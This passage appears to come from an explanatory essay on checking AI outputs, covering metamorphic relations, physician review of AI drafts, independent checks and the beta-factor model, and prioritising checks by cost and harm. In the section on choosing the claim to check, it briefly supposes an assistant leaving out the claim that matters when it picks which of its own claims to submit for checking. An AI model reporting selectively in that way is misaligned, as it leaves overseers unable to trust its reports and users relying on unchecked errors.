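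Ordinary software allows more exact relations. Chen and colleagues describe a study of six programs in which three to six varied relations, on average, revealed at least 90% of the faults that a full oracle could detect. The method also takes little effort, because a tester writes a relation once and can then apply it to millions of inputs without labels (Terragni, 2026, *From Untestable to Testable*).

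A relation is more powerful if somebody proves that the program always obeys it. Suppose the correct function f and the program P both satisfy f(kx) = k · f(x) for every whole number k except 0. If a tester verifies that P(2) = f(2), then

P(2k) = k · P(2) = k · f(2) = f(2k),

so one verified answer establishes the program's answer for every even number except 0.

### Expert review

When no other check is available, an expert can read the output. An expert who finds the answer plausible has only given a second opinion, unless they also verify it, as a caseworker does by looking up the law.

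Biro and colleagues (2025) had physicians review AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, after errors had been included in some of the drafts. PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average. If 6% of drafts were wrong and reviewers missed two-thirds of those, about 4% of the approved drafts would be wrong.

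Reviewers did much better in other studies. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked notes produced by speech recognition. One possible reason for the difference is that a doctor who was at the appointment can compare the note with their own memory of it, which is evidence independent of the draft.

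*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes a similar case. One of 50 AI drafts recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed this from their notes and the least experienced left it in, but one case is not enough to establish a detection rate. The audit also found six omissions, which are harder to catch because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there. When the physicians wrote notes without the AI, they left out the same items in 21 of 36 cases, which suggests that most of the items were unimportant.

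### Choosing the claim to check

All of these checks apply to a claim as stated, but the user may conclude something different from it. A citation check would confirm the true statement "The official page gives a limit of $2,000", but the woman will falsely conclude from it that she cannot apply.

The office should therefore write down the claim the user will rely on, here "A person with a monthly income of $2,100 cannot apply on 3 July", and check that claim. It helps if someone other than the producer writes it, as happened with the Riemann hypothesis, because an assistant that chooses which of its own claims to submit may leave out the one that matters.

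### What independence is worth

Two checks can catch errors that one would miss, but only if they don't miss the same ones. If each misses 10% of errors independently, both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. The beta-factor model from reliability engineering allows for common causes. Let q be the share of errors that each check misses, and β the share of those misses that come from a cause affecting both checks. Then

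share that both miss = βq + [(1 − β)q]².

With q = 10% and β = 30%, this is 0.03 + 0.07² ≈ 3.5%. The table applies the formula to the 600 wrong answers that the benefits office's assistant gives each day.

| Misses with a common cause (β) | Errors that both checks miss | Wrong answers that remain |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 6 |
| 10% | 1.8% | 11 |
| 30% | 3.5% | 21 |
| 100% | 10.0% | 60 |

If β is 30%, adding a third check with the same weakness lowers the total miss rate only from 3.5% to 3.0%, because the common cause alone accounts for 3%. Keeping two checks and lowering β to 10% would reduce the total to 1.8%. Halving each check's miss rate to 5% instead would reduce it to 1.6%.

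The office could estimate β by planting wrong answers and counting how many each check misses. If each check misses 100 of 1,000 planted errors, and 35 of those are missed by both, β is about 30%. But planted errors may not have the same causes as real ones. Two caseworkers using the same outdated handbook might each catch 90% of planted errors and still approve every answer that uses the old income limit.

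Lean's developers address the same problem by recommending several checkers. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that a bug in one would hopefully not be in another. In 2026, AI models became very good at finding such bugs, and several turned up in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. A flaw in Lean's logic would have affected all of them. Breitner therefore wrote a checker with a formal proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement, provided that standard set theory is consistent. This removes a flaw in the logic as a possible common cause of error, which another ordinary checker could not do. Breitner's checker was one of those that accepted the Riemann proof.

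### Cost and the choice of outputs

Some tasks take far less work to check than to do. Finding the factors of 8,051 by dividing it by 2, 3, 5 and each later prime takes 23 divisions, but checking them takes one multiplication. For numbers with hundreds of digits, the multiplication is still almost instant, while finding the factors may be beyond any existing computer. Formal proofs are also easier to check than to find, although checking them can require expensive machines. Xena reports that checking a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem required a computer with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

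Claims that something exists are often easy to check because the producer can supply an example, while claims that something does not exist are usually harder. A person can confirm that a route is 12 km long by adding up the lengths of its roads, but might have to search the whole network again to confirm that no route is shorter.

Sometimes the producer can supply evidence for this too. In the route example, it could give each junction a number, with 0 at the starting point, so that the numbers at the two ends of any road differ by no more than the road's length. The number at the destination then cannot exceed the length of any route there. If that number is 12 km, no route is shorter than 12 km, and the checker can confirm this by looking at each road once.

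Many everyday tasks have no such shortcut. A reviewer has to read the original document to verify that a summary omits nothing important, and no one can verify a forecast until the outcome is known. For such tasks, checking an output may take as long as producing it, so an operator has to choose which outputs to check.

Appearance can be a poor guide for an operator who has no alarm and is looking for suspicious outputs. Singha Roy and colleagues found that, within a given system, how much a claim was overstated had almost no relation to its length or the number of documents cited. Overstatement was only weakly correlated with the length of the whole report (0.12).

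Consequences are a better basis for the choice. The value of a check per minute is roughly

chance of an error × harm from the error × share of errors the check catches / minutes needed.

Suppose 6% of the office's answers are wrong on every topic, and a five-minute lookup catches every error. If wrongly telling someone not to apply costs that person $1,200, the lookup prevents an average loss of $72. If a wrong answer about opening hours costs $5, the same lookup prevents an average loss of 30 cents. A caseworker who can do 96 lookups in eight hours should spend most of them on answers that tell people not to apply. Some random checks are still worthwhile, because the office may have misjudged which answers are most often wrong or most harmful.

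The office can save even more time by checking the claims that answers rely on instead of checking each answer. The outdated claim that the limit is $2,000 makes 400 answers a day wrong. If a program groups answers by the claims they rely on, a caseworker can look up the limit once, in five minutes, and correct all 400.
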